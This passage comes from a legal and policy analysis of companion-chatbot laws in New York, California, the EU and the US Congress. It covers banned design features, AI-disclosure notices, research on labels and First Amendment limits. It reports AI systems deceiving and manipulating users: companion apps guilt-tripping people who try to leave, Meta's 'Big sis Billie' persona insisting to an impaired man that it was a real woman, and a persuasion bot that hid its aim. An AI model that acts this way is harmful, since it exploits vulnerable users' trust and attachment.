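| Relationship-building | Makes AI seem more like a friend | Bans implying a relationship | Covers romance and claims of a special bond |
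| Memory | Makes a chatbot seem more intelligent | Bans most use of personal matters | Off unless a parent changes it, with exceptions |
| Natural voice | Makes a human author seem more likely | Does not name it | Does not name it |
| Saying "I" | Weak | Does not name it | Does not name it |
| Opinions | Not isolated in these experiments | Bans them | Does not name them |
| Flattery | Not isolated in these experiments | Bans it | Covers only disproportionate flattery |

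The bans only partly match the evidence. Neither law names voice, which has decent evidence behind it, while New York bans opinions without comparable support. A feature can still deserve a ban for reasons unrelated to beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 goodbyes across six companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the companion responded with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In controlled chats with adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. New York's ban on emotional appeals would be sensible even if all those users knew the companion felt nothing.

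### Peanuts, praise and friendship scores

New York's limit on memory could stop a chatbot from warning a child about an allergy the child mentioned the day before. In the Future of Privacy Forum's version of this example, which Brinsa describes, the child asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot could partly work around the limit by telling every child who asks that the candy contains peanuts. But this approach wouldn't help a child whose medicine reacts badly with grapefruit, because few chatbots would mention that reaction to everyone.

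California avoided the problem with an exception. SB 1119 requires memory between conversations to be off by default, but its definition of such memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety. A parent can also turn memory on. New York could add the same exception in one sentence. Before it does, the attorney general might be able to make a narrower fix by regulation, though a regulation cannot contradict the statute.

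The Forum's other example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Brinsa says this could be either encouragement or prohibited flattery. The sentence has a more basic problem in New York, because pride is a human emotion and being proud of someone suggests a relationship. An operator could replace it with "Telling someone was a good decision," which praises the act without describing the chatbot's feelings. Even that might count as flattery under a strict reading, but California's wording, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context," clearly permits it.

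The ban on unprompted emotional questions could do more harm. If a 13-year-old writes, "I failed the test and I can't go home tonight," a good school counselor would ask whether the child feels safe. A chatbot that asks the same question may have gone "beyond a direct response to a user prompt." The attorney general probably would not sue over it, but a cautious company might still train its chatbot not to ask. California's restrictions expressly do not prevent a companion chatbot from giving children information or resources about abuse, neglect and bullying.

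Both lists also have gaps. New York forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it has "human emotions," so a companion could say that it feels "a kind of loneliness only machines know." The neighboring clauses on emotional appeals and deception would probably cover this, but an operator could argue that the rule allows it, and the wording should not leave room for that argument. California's phrase "capable of emotion" avoids this gap because it isn't limited to human emotions.

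Other features may mislead without stating anything. An app might have a friendship score that rises each day a child visits and a cartoon face that droops when the child stays away. The clause on emotion in SB 1119 might not apply, because "claiming" hardly describes a drooping face, but its clause against suggesting that the child needs to return could. New York's "suggesting" fits better, and the state's attorney general could add friendship scores to the list by regulation. That power is the best answer to the complaint that lists go out of date, although a company can change its app in an afternoon, faster than the attorney general can add to the list.

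A list of banned features can't remove every cue either. The review by Freire and colleagues cites a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Since people see emotion even in moving shapes, some will see affection in a chatbot that complies with every clause. A design-feature rule can reduce how often that happens and stop companies from encouraging it.

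### The industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls New York's law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group argues that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and that the law's vague wording raises free-speech concerns. The tutoring objection is plausible, because a company that cannot reliably stop its product from giving opinions and praise may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to keep testing.

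The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It objected that the bill imposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on conduct that deceives nobody, and it wanted the state to give the 2025 companion law time to work first. The earlier version also allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages. The enacted text instead leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but it keeps strict liability.

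Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, answered that legislators could no longer look parents in the eye and tell them "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously." Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Bores cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that interactions with ChatGPT led to his suicide. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* reports that Bores argued in the debate that a company that cannot make its chatbot safe for children should not offer it to them. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

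Bores's reply is persuasive for the clause on self-harm but less so for the clauses that the industry mainly complains about, because no one has suggested that a chatbot's opinion of a poem endangers a child. The sponsors have a better argument for those clauses. Their memo, which Brinsa describes, discusses chatbots that make young users feel guilty for abandoning them by simulating sadness. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, likewise treats personification, emotional engagement and the use of personal data as ways to simulate companionship. On this view, opinions, praise and memory matter because together they create an attachment that makes dangerous advice more persuasive. The experiments on relationship-building support part of that argument, but they do not show that a ban must cover each feature separately.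 A clause against using the features together to simulate a relationship would still allow the tutor to say it likes a poem.

### The persona, the lonely companion and the honest answer

In case B, a general assistant playing a persona answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks whether it is a person. New York's law bans even fictional human characters for minors, so if the user is a minor there, the operator is in breach whether or not the question was sincere. The law has no effect if the operator has properly established that the user is an adult. California's SB 1119 and Washington's rule apply only if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The GUARD Act bill would also cover general assistants and adult users, so it fits this case best if a court reads "programmed to ensure" as a duty of result.

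Of the examples, these laws handle the lonely companion in case C best. When it tells a 14-year-old in New York that it was lonely without them, that sentence suggests a human emotion, implies a personal relationship and makes an emotional appeal, so the attorney general needs no survey or theory of consciousness to prove a violation. In California the remark implies that the companion is capable of emotion, and the outcome depends on the operator's precautions. A company that had tested for such remarks and filtered nearly all of them would have a good defense. China would forbid the companion if it were playing the child's partner or relative. The same remark from a "study buddy" would raise the harder question of dependence.

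If the user is an adult, the remark is lawful in New York once the operator has checked their age. In California, an operator that gives everyone the protections for children instead of checking ages would have to take the same precautions against claims of loneliness with the adult. China's rules would apply only if the companion's behavior induced dependence or manipulated the user into harmful decisions.

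In case D, an assistant says it does not know whether it is conscious. California's term "claiming" does not cover that answer, but New York's "suggesting" may, and a strict reader could even call the answer a personal opinion. Kang and colleagues found that self-reflection makes a model seem more conscious, so there is some reason to worry about this answer even though it is honest. An operator can reduce the risk by having the chatbot describe the scientific debate instead of examining itself. "Scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and there is no accepted test" gives a child the same information.

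## What notices must say and whether they work

Unlike a ban on a feature, a notice leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a statement about it. By mid-2026, every companion law that the states had enacted required reminders that the user is dealing with an AI, according to MultiState. Legislatures may want a notice to correct a false belief, as when a patient learns that the voice on the phone is software. They may want it to remind someone who already knew they were talking to an AI, such as a companion user several hours into a conversation. Or they may want it to change what people do, for instance by getting a teenager to log off. A notice can achieve one of these aims without the others, so proof that people read and understood it does not show that it made them safer.

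### Content, moment and frequency

The notice clause in New York's 2025 companion law, now Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, is a single sentence that sets a three-hour interval for notices (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets the same interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors, and adds a suggestion to take a break. The table compares these duties with later state laws, the GUARD Act bill in Congress and the EU's rules.

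| Law | What the notice must convey | When it first appears | When it appears again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law (all users) | The user is not communicating with a human | Start of an interaction, at most once a day | Every three hours of continuing interaction |
| California, SB 243 (known minors) | The chatbot is AI and not human; take a break | No moment set | Every three hours of continuing interaction |
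| California, SB 1119 (children, from July 2027) | The child is dealing with an AI | No moment set | "Periodically" in extended interactions |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | The user is dealing with an AI | Varies | Every three hours, all users |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | The same | Varies | Every three hours, minors |
| Connecticut, Washington | The same | Start of an interaction | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors |
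| Utah, consumer transactions | The person is dealing with generative AI and not a human | When the person clearly asks | Whenever the person clearly asks |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | The chatbot is AI and not human | Before the user gets access | After seven days away, and whenever the user asks |
| GUARD Act bill | The chatbot is AI and not human | Start of each conversation | Not required |
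| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | The user is dealing with an AI | By the first interaction | In riskier settings, when asked, and when the user seems confused |

New York's statute does not define a "continuing" interaction. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening gets one notice a day and never gets the three-hour reminder. Someone who opens the app thirty times a day for ten minutes each time spends five hours on it and may also get only one notice, unless a court adds the sessions together. The reminder mostly reaches people who chat for hours without stopping, and can miss habitual users who are just as attached.

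California's SB 1119 drops the fixed interval. Operators must instead choose how often to repeat a child's notice, and must present it in language and a format that suit a child. The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a reminder after three hours would never appear unless a parent had lifted the limits.

The change seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 does not delay its deletion of SB 243's duties toward known minors, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California statutes signed in 2026 do. The section requiring the new notice does not take effect until July 1. In between, an operator would have to notify a 14-year-old in California only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Many operators will probably keep their reminders anyway because other states require them.

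Utah relies mainly on users to ask whether they are dealing with AI. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it to anyone who clearly asks. People who ask want to know, so they are unlikely to ignore the answer. But someone who is sure they are talking to a human has no reason to ask. For mental health chatbots, where a mistake could matter more, the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) also requires a notice before the first use and another when a user returns after a week away. The second notice reminds the user without interrupting a conversation.

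The GUARD Act originally called for a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The U.S. Senate substitute drops that reminder and keeps only the opening notice. It also requires a message "at reasonably regular intervals" saying that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. These priorities make some sense, because few people forget that an assistant is software, but many could start treating its advice as a doctor's. However, a chatbot that explains a blood test result soon after displaying this message contradicts it.

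### The Commission's advice on notices

Paragraphs 34 to 40 of the European Commission's guidelines let providers choose how to give notice, as long as the information is clear, distinguishable and suited to the people likely to see it. The notice must be explicit about the system's "artificial, non-human nature". If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice.

The Commission lists several notices that are not enough on their own, including disclosures buried in terms and conditions. Users can't see or hear a watermark that only software can detect. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous because it can also describe a person. With "Services on this website use AI", users can't tell whether the chat window is one of those services, and "this system uses LLMs" doesn't explain what the technology means for them. On the phone, a distinctive tone can help callers with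 poor eyesight recognize an AI, but the system must also identify itself in words.

In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough. The Commission worries about "banner blindness," the habit of ignoring messages that appear too often. It considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as systems that talk to children or elderly people, systems that give advice on health, money or law, and companion systems, because users may become attached to them. Unlike New York, it sets no interval for reminders. A provider can display a permanent badge or repeat the notice after an interruption, and can adapt either to its product. But a regulator who thinks the provider chose badly has no required interval to cite.

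Paragraph 40 ends with the duty to disclose whenever a user asks or seems confused, whatever the system's level of risk. This goes well beyond Utah's rule for consumer transactions. A customer who tells a support bot "you must be exhausted after such a long shift" hasn't asked whether it is human, but the remark is decent evidence that they think it is. The system will sometimes mistake a joke for confusion, but an unnecessary disclosure does little harm.

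### What an AI label changes

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a label much like the one the EU requires. In it, 1,500 UK adults gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues, chatted briefly with an AI that argued for a particular position, and then gave their opinion again. The AI's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. One randomly chosen group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and the AI's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

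Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. A small study could miss a real effect, so the researchers set a range of 3.7 points in either direction before they began and tested whether the label's effect fell inside it, which it did. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. By contrast, showing people the instructions cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points.

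Almost 98 percent of participants who saw the label remembered it, but they learned nothing from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99 percent of people said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of the unlabeled group remembered seeing a label, so regulators may struggle to prove from users' memories that a notice was missing.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier studies with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labeling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. The second result suggests that even a notice that corrects a real mistake may not change the person's behavior. Such a notice can still be worth having,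 because someone who learns that a caller is software no longer holds a false belief about it and can decide whether to continue.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions worked because they contained something people didn't know. People who read the instructions also judged the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable. These results may not generalize, because the experiment used one model and one style of persuasion, on issues chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. The effect may also fade as people get used to such disclosures. And a company could describe its purpose dishonestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

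For AI companions, a comparable notice might read, "The company that runs this companion earns more if you keep your subscription." It would address the belief that the AI acts for its user rather than its operator, which existing laws mostly ignore. We don't know whether it would weaken anyone's attachment. A notice can probably protect someone's opinion about a policy they have discussed for a few minutes more easily than it can change their habit of talking to the same character every night.

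### Reminders and attachment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether periodic reminders reduce users' attachment to a companion chatbot or their belief that it has feelings, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* reports that its research participants, who turned to general chatbots when alone and often upset, knew they were not talking to a human and still found comfort in the conversations.

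Part of the problem is that the required reminders don't address whether the companion has feelings. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo describes New York's law as also requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion." The enacted clause doesn't require this, and the phrase appears to come from an earlier bill. Such a statement would at least address the belief that matters for companions, but it would also make operators claim something nobody can prove, although the word "human" makes the claim easier to defend. A safer notice would be, "This program produces statements about feelings. There is no accepted evidence that it has any." Operators could give that notice without taking a position on consciousness.

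A more serious objection is that reminders may harm the people they are supposed to protect. Campos-Castillo, of Michigan State University, and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, argue this in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on February 18, 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that people who are attached to chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn their classmates against them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that no human is listening could encourage users to confide more and become more dependent.

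Another concern is that reminders can distress users. Some users take comfort in a companion but are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder can bring that sadness back when they are most alone. Campos-Castillo told Higley that a vulnerable user might develop suicidal thoughts from wanting to join the companion. She pointed to Washington Post coverage of two teenagers who had talked regularly with chatbots before they died, and whose notebooks contained a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities. She added that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health struggles drove both.

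Some steps of this argument have much better support than others. Several studies support the claim that attached users know they are talking to software. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, found that disclosure to an AI companion can heighten dependence and attachment. But engagement had a consistent effect too, and the study suggests that companionship may deepen through sustained interaction alone, without very personal disclosures. If so, a reminder that leads users to confide more might add little to their attachment. None of these studies measured what happens after a reminder appears, and nobody has shown that a reminder contributed to a suicide.

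For users who already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder can only bring that fact to mind. If that can make one user sadder or more trusting, it might lead another to stop chatting. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't claim to know which reaction is more common, and they call for research on the question. Laestadius also limits the criticism to "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation," so it doesn't rule out notices for people who are confused.

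Reminders are harder to defend if they appear at the worst possible moment, although supporters can fairly reply that a short message is a mild intervention and that legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. The European Commission names emotional distress as a setting where reminders are likely to be necessary, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that reminders do the most damage when someone is lonely or isolated. New York requires a reminder after three hours regardless of what the user has just written. A statute could instead let the operator postpone the reminder while a user is in crisis and show a crisis line number in its place. The regulator could still be almost as certain about compliance, because the operator's logs would record why the reminder was late.

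A trial could resolve much of this by randomly assigning companion users to get no reminders, the standard text or a text about feelings, then comparing their loneliness, dependence and beliefs about the companion after a month. Kirk and colleagues have already run month-long trials with relationship-seeking chatbots, so the design is practical, but a trial with vulnerable users would need crisis support and a rule for stopping early.

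*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes how, within six months, companion chatbots stopped being a "low-risk" application subject only to basic transparency duties. If the aim is to reduce the time children spend with these chatbots, a law can limit that time directly, as California's SB 1119 does. A child can get around a time limit by opening a second app, but the limit doesn't depend on how the child reacts to a notice.

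### When the chatbot contradicts the notice

In August 2025 Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie," Meta's AI persona. The persona flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. In March 2025 he set out to catch a train there, fell on the way and died three days later.

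According to Reuters, a label at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the persona's first few messages pushed it off the screen. Nobody can know whether Wongbandue read it. If he did, he had to choose between believing one impersonal line from a company and believing a series of affectionate messages, addressed to him, that denied it. Those denials answered his own doubts and came after the label was no longer visible.

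His case doesn't show how often this happens, and his impairment made him unusually easy to mislead. But it does qualify the claim that users of companion chatbots already know what they are talking to. Nearly all of them may know, but the few who don't may still suffer most of the harm that comes from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

More frequent labels would probably have helped only partly. Under New York's rule, a user who exchanges short messages over several days should see a notice each day, which is better than a notice that disappears at the start. But he would still have to weigh each notice against the persona's assurances. The EU's duty fits the problem more closely, because a user who plans a journey to a chatbot's apartment is plainly confused, whether or not he asks a question. The system would then have to correct him in the conversation he is reading.

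Laws that protect businesses for giving notices should also address chatbots that contradict those notices. Utah protects a business from enforcement of the state's disclosure duty if its AI clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction. An operator could argue that a permanent badge meets this condition even if the chatbot claims to be a woman in New York. Regulators could answer that a disclosure is not clear while the chatbot is denying it, but the statute does not settle the point. A better clause would withdraw the protection as soon as the chatbot contradicts the notice. Combined with a ban on claiming to be human, it would give operators a strong reason to test how their personas respond when asked whether they are human.

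### The phone agent and the lonely companion

In case A, one sentence at the start of the call can correct the mistaken belief that the phone agent is human. "This is an AI system calling for Dr. Lee's office" would satisfy the EU's guidelines, which also require agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. "This is Dr. Lee's assistant" would not, because a human could say the same. A two-minute call hardly needs a reminder, unless an employee joins and then hands the call back to the agent.

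Utah's general rule would leave many people uninformed because it depends on a clear request. A patient who asks "Am I talking to a machine?" has made one, but a patient who says "Your voice sounds strange" probably has not. The companion laws don't apply to a booking agent, and the GUARD Act bill exempts chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. Nearly all participants in the UK experiment recognized the AI without help, but a patient on the phone may not, so the experiment is no reason to doubt the value of a notice here.

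For the lonely companion in case C, New York's notice would be accurate but almost irrelevant, because "you are not communicating with a human" doesn't contradict "I missed you." An adult who takes the companion's remark literally could read the notice every day and still believe that the software gets lonely. For a 14-year-old in California, SB 243 adds a suggestion to take a break, which may shorten the conversation but doesn't address what the child believes about the companion.

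A useful notice would have to address the specific claim. If a companion character says it was lonely while the user was away, the app could display, "This program was not running while you were away," provided the server logs confirm it. The notice should appear outside the character's own messages and soon after the remark, because a notice shown days before or after will not help much. For a child, preventing the remark is simpler than correcting it afterward. For an adult who enjoys the character, a factual line beside the chat would let the fiction continue, but researchers would still have to test whether it changes what the adult believes.

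## What free speech law and federal law allow

In the United States, an operator can ask a court to strike down one of these rules under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The Fourteenth Amendment extends that limit to the states. Because chatbots produce words, operators can bring this challenge against nearly any rule on what chatbots must or may not tell people.

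Courts review some kinds of rules more strictly than others. Fraud has no constitutional protection, so a rule against intentional deception, like California's SB 1001, is the easiest to defend. Courts apply a lenient test to required notices as long as they are plainly factual. Bans on particular statements usually face the strictest test, unless the statements are part of selling something.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

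This all assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have not settled. The first prominent ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss them on that ground (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025).

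Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," according to Courthouse News. The company had compared chatbots to other media that the First Amendment protects but had not explained how they were similar. The order is more cautious than some headlines suggested. According to a news report carried by MTSU, Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage," and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The users' right could matter more for companion laws, because adults who want to hear from a chatbot have rights even if the software has none.

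In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the legal scholar Jane Bambauer observed that the order treats defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions," as the product. A claim that an app lacked age checks could therefore succeed even if everything its characters wrote was speech.

FIRE, a civil liberties group, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) made a similar criticism. The parties settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling, and one district court's order does not bind other district courts.

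By July 2026, courts had given no definitive guidance on whether AI output is speech, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* That month Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Such a case can go ahead whether or not AI output is speech, because defamation is an old exception to the First Amendment. The question arises more directly in a suit against OpenAI, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped plan a shooting at Florida State University. She told a federal court in October that the company could not use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

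As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over a companion-chatbot law. New York's S9051B takes effect on January 1, so a challenge could come soon.

### Arguments over bots as speakers

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo examined the earlier wave of bot laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They warned that if an account denies being a bot, an official may have to unmask its owner to check. A duty to disclose looks harmless at first because it neither censors a message nor names the person behind it. Disclosure rules can also give platforms and foreign governments a tool for suppressing accounts they dislike. Lamo and Calo regarded bots as a new medium that can inform, entertain and criticize, and urged legislators to be cautious.

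Their strongest point concerns anonymous accounts on social networks. It is much weaker when applied to a company that openly sells a chatbot, because establishing that Replika is software doesn't require unmasking anyone. The point still applies to a hobbyist who runs a satirical bot for free, which is a good reason to limit disclosure duties to businesses.

Others deny that language models speak at all. The *Columbia Journalism Review* column cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together sequences of words without reference to meaning. The column concludes that the output lacks "communicative intent" and so isn't speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that otherwise the government could determine what AI may tell people. This consequence is hard to accept, because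 a state could then forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and users would lose information whether or not the software meant anything by it.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current doctrine protects AI output, but regrets the result. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the editorial control of whoever publishes it, and that companies can now use the First Amendment as a "generalized veto on governance itself." A drafter should plan for courts to treat chatbot output as speech, because a rule that survives on that assumption will also survive if they decide otherwise.

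### Notices under Zauderer and NIFLA

Courts are normally as suspicious of a law that makes someone speak as of one that silences them. The main exception for businesses comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as informing shoppers which country their meat comes from.

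*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) tightened this test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no license. Although this was a fact about the centers themselves, California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion, and the burden was too heavy. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in larger type and in as many as 13 languages.

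"This is an AI system and not a human" easily passes most of this test. It is true, it concerns the operator's own product, and it takes one line. For the phone agent in case A, it also corrects a mistake that people actually make. Companion notices are harder to defend under the requirement of a real risk of confusion. An operator challenging New York's daily notice could cite the evidence that companion users already know they are talking to software, and argue that the notice addresses a confusion that hardly exists. California's SB 243 is safer on this point because it requires the notice for adults only when a reasonable person would likely be confused.

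Frequent disclosures can also be a burden. Under the GUARD Act bill, someone who asks a general voice assistant twenty unrelated questions a day might have to hear both the AI notice and the disclaimer of professional services twenty times. The disclaimer may also be false for some products, and under *Zauderer* a state can't require a false statement. SB 243's reminder to take a break is legally vulnerable for a different reason, because it is advice, not a fact.

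A required notice saying "This AI has no feelings" would probably fail a free speech challenge. Whether an AI could be conscious is an open question, and the operator may disagree with the state's answer. The closest precedent is *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a Californian cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was in dispute. The court also rejected the state's alternative wording, which explained that an international agency considered the chemical probably carcinogenic while the US Environmental Protection Agency did not. A notice that "there is no accepted evidence" of feelings might face the same objection, although it describes the evidence more evenly. "Software generates this character's statements about its feelings" is safer because no one disputes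 it.

Pending suits may clarify how far states can go beyond such facts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York on November 13, 2026 over mental health warnings on social media, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls "state-scripted." Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group is also challenging a similar California law, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked one in Colorado. If NetChoice wins, a label saying that AI companions cause dependence would be hard to defend, but a notice that a chatbot is an AI would not be, since it makes no claim about health.

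### Bans on what a chatbot may say

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Courts then usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive rule would work as well, the law fails. A ban on chatbots claiming to be sentient is content-based. Because it lets a chatbot deny being sentient but not assert it, the ban may also discriminate by viewpoint, which courts treat as worse.

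Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, though the justices accepted that the government can punish lies told to obtain money or other benefits. A state that wants to punish a false "yes, I'm human" must therefore connect it to some harm. The state has a good argument in case B, since the user asked sincerely and may rely on the answer. The rule is also narrow, because it leaves the persona free to say anything else.

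Protecting children is a compelling interest, but the state must still show that the ban is necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The studies offered in the law's defense showed correlations and small effects, and the law did not restrict other violent media. The Court also rejected California's argument that games were different because they were interactive, noting that books had let readers choose the plot since 1969.

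New York would face a similar argument, because a character in a novel can tell a child, "I am lonely." The state could reply that an AI system, unlike a novel, can address a child by name, remember her troubles and answer her late at night. The state would also need better evidence than the existing experiments, most of which involved adults.

Recent decisions have been more favorable to states. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test when it upheld age checks for pornography sites. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. *netchoice*, a series of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Gellis, attributes that ruling to "moral panic." Both laws controlled access to a service, while most of New York's clauses restrict the content of a service's output.

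Rules about how an app works are easier to defend than rules about what it says. California's default time limits for children, for example, apply whatever the companion talks about. But the distinction isn't always obvious. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of California's limits on addictive feeds stand for the time being while blocking a rule that hid "like" counts from minors, because it singled out particular content. A ban on friendship scores could fail for the same reason. New York's memory limit could also be challenged as a restriction on speech, since the Supreme Court treated restrictions on the use of prescription data that way in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

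### Statements that sell something

Commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a transaction, gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may ban it if it is misleading. To restrict commercial speech that isn't misleading, the state needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves that interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

Effect-based rules have a firm legal basis when a sales bot claims to be human or an advertisement promises a companion that "really loves you." The law also supports rules against unsupported claims. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC require evidence for health claims about pomegranate juice, but did not let it require two clinical trials in every case.

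Most of what a companion says is hard to classify as commercial speech because it is the product itself. A publisher sells novels, but the sentences in them are not commercial speech. "I was lonely without you" in case C is probably closer to the novel if the companion says it in the middle of a story, while "I'll be lonely unless you renew" is closer to an advertisement. A court could go either way on a remark made just as a subscription runs out, so a drafter should write the connection to payment into the rule.

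### Vague words and blameless operators

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws that affect speech. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that barred groups on sidewalks from behaving in a way "annoying" to passersby, because people differ in what annoys them. New York leaves "flattery" undefined, and the term has much the same problem.

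"Relationship" is somewhat clearer, but a tutor that writes "we've made real progress this month" has arguably implied one. New York's attorney general could narrow both terms by regulation before anyone sues. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) would also help the state, because it requires anyone challenging a whole law to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones. An operator would do better to challenge only the flattery clause, since the self-harm clause has many obviously valid applications.

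New York's strict liability creates a separate First Amendment risk. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such liability would sell only books they had read. An operator can't read every reply in advance either, so it may block much lawful speech to avoid a rare unlawful sentence.

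A pending case could show how this reasoning applies to AI. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026)). In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. The ruling would not bind courts in New York, but they would probably read it closely.

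### Wording that would probably survive

| Kind of rule | Safer wording | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | "No person may knowingly represent a chatbot as human to obtain money, property or personal information." | Describes fraud |
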